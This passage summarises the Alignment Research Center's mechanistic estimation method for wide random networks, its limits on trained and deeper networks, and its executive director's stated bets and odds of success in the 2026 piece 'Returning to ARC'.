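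The method relies on these networks being untrained. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, particular departures from the normal distribution can become much more important in a trained network, and the method would have to know which ones to track. The center's researchers suspect that some kind of advice, updated at every step of training, could provide this information, but they expect trained networks to be much more difficult than random ones. Depth is also a problem, since the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers.

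In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the center's new executive director says its work rests on two bets. The first is that everything a network does has an explanation, which the director thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which the director gives less than a 50% chance. The director gives the center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals, which include explaining models trained on real-world data, before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, the director thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.
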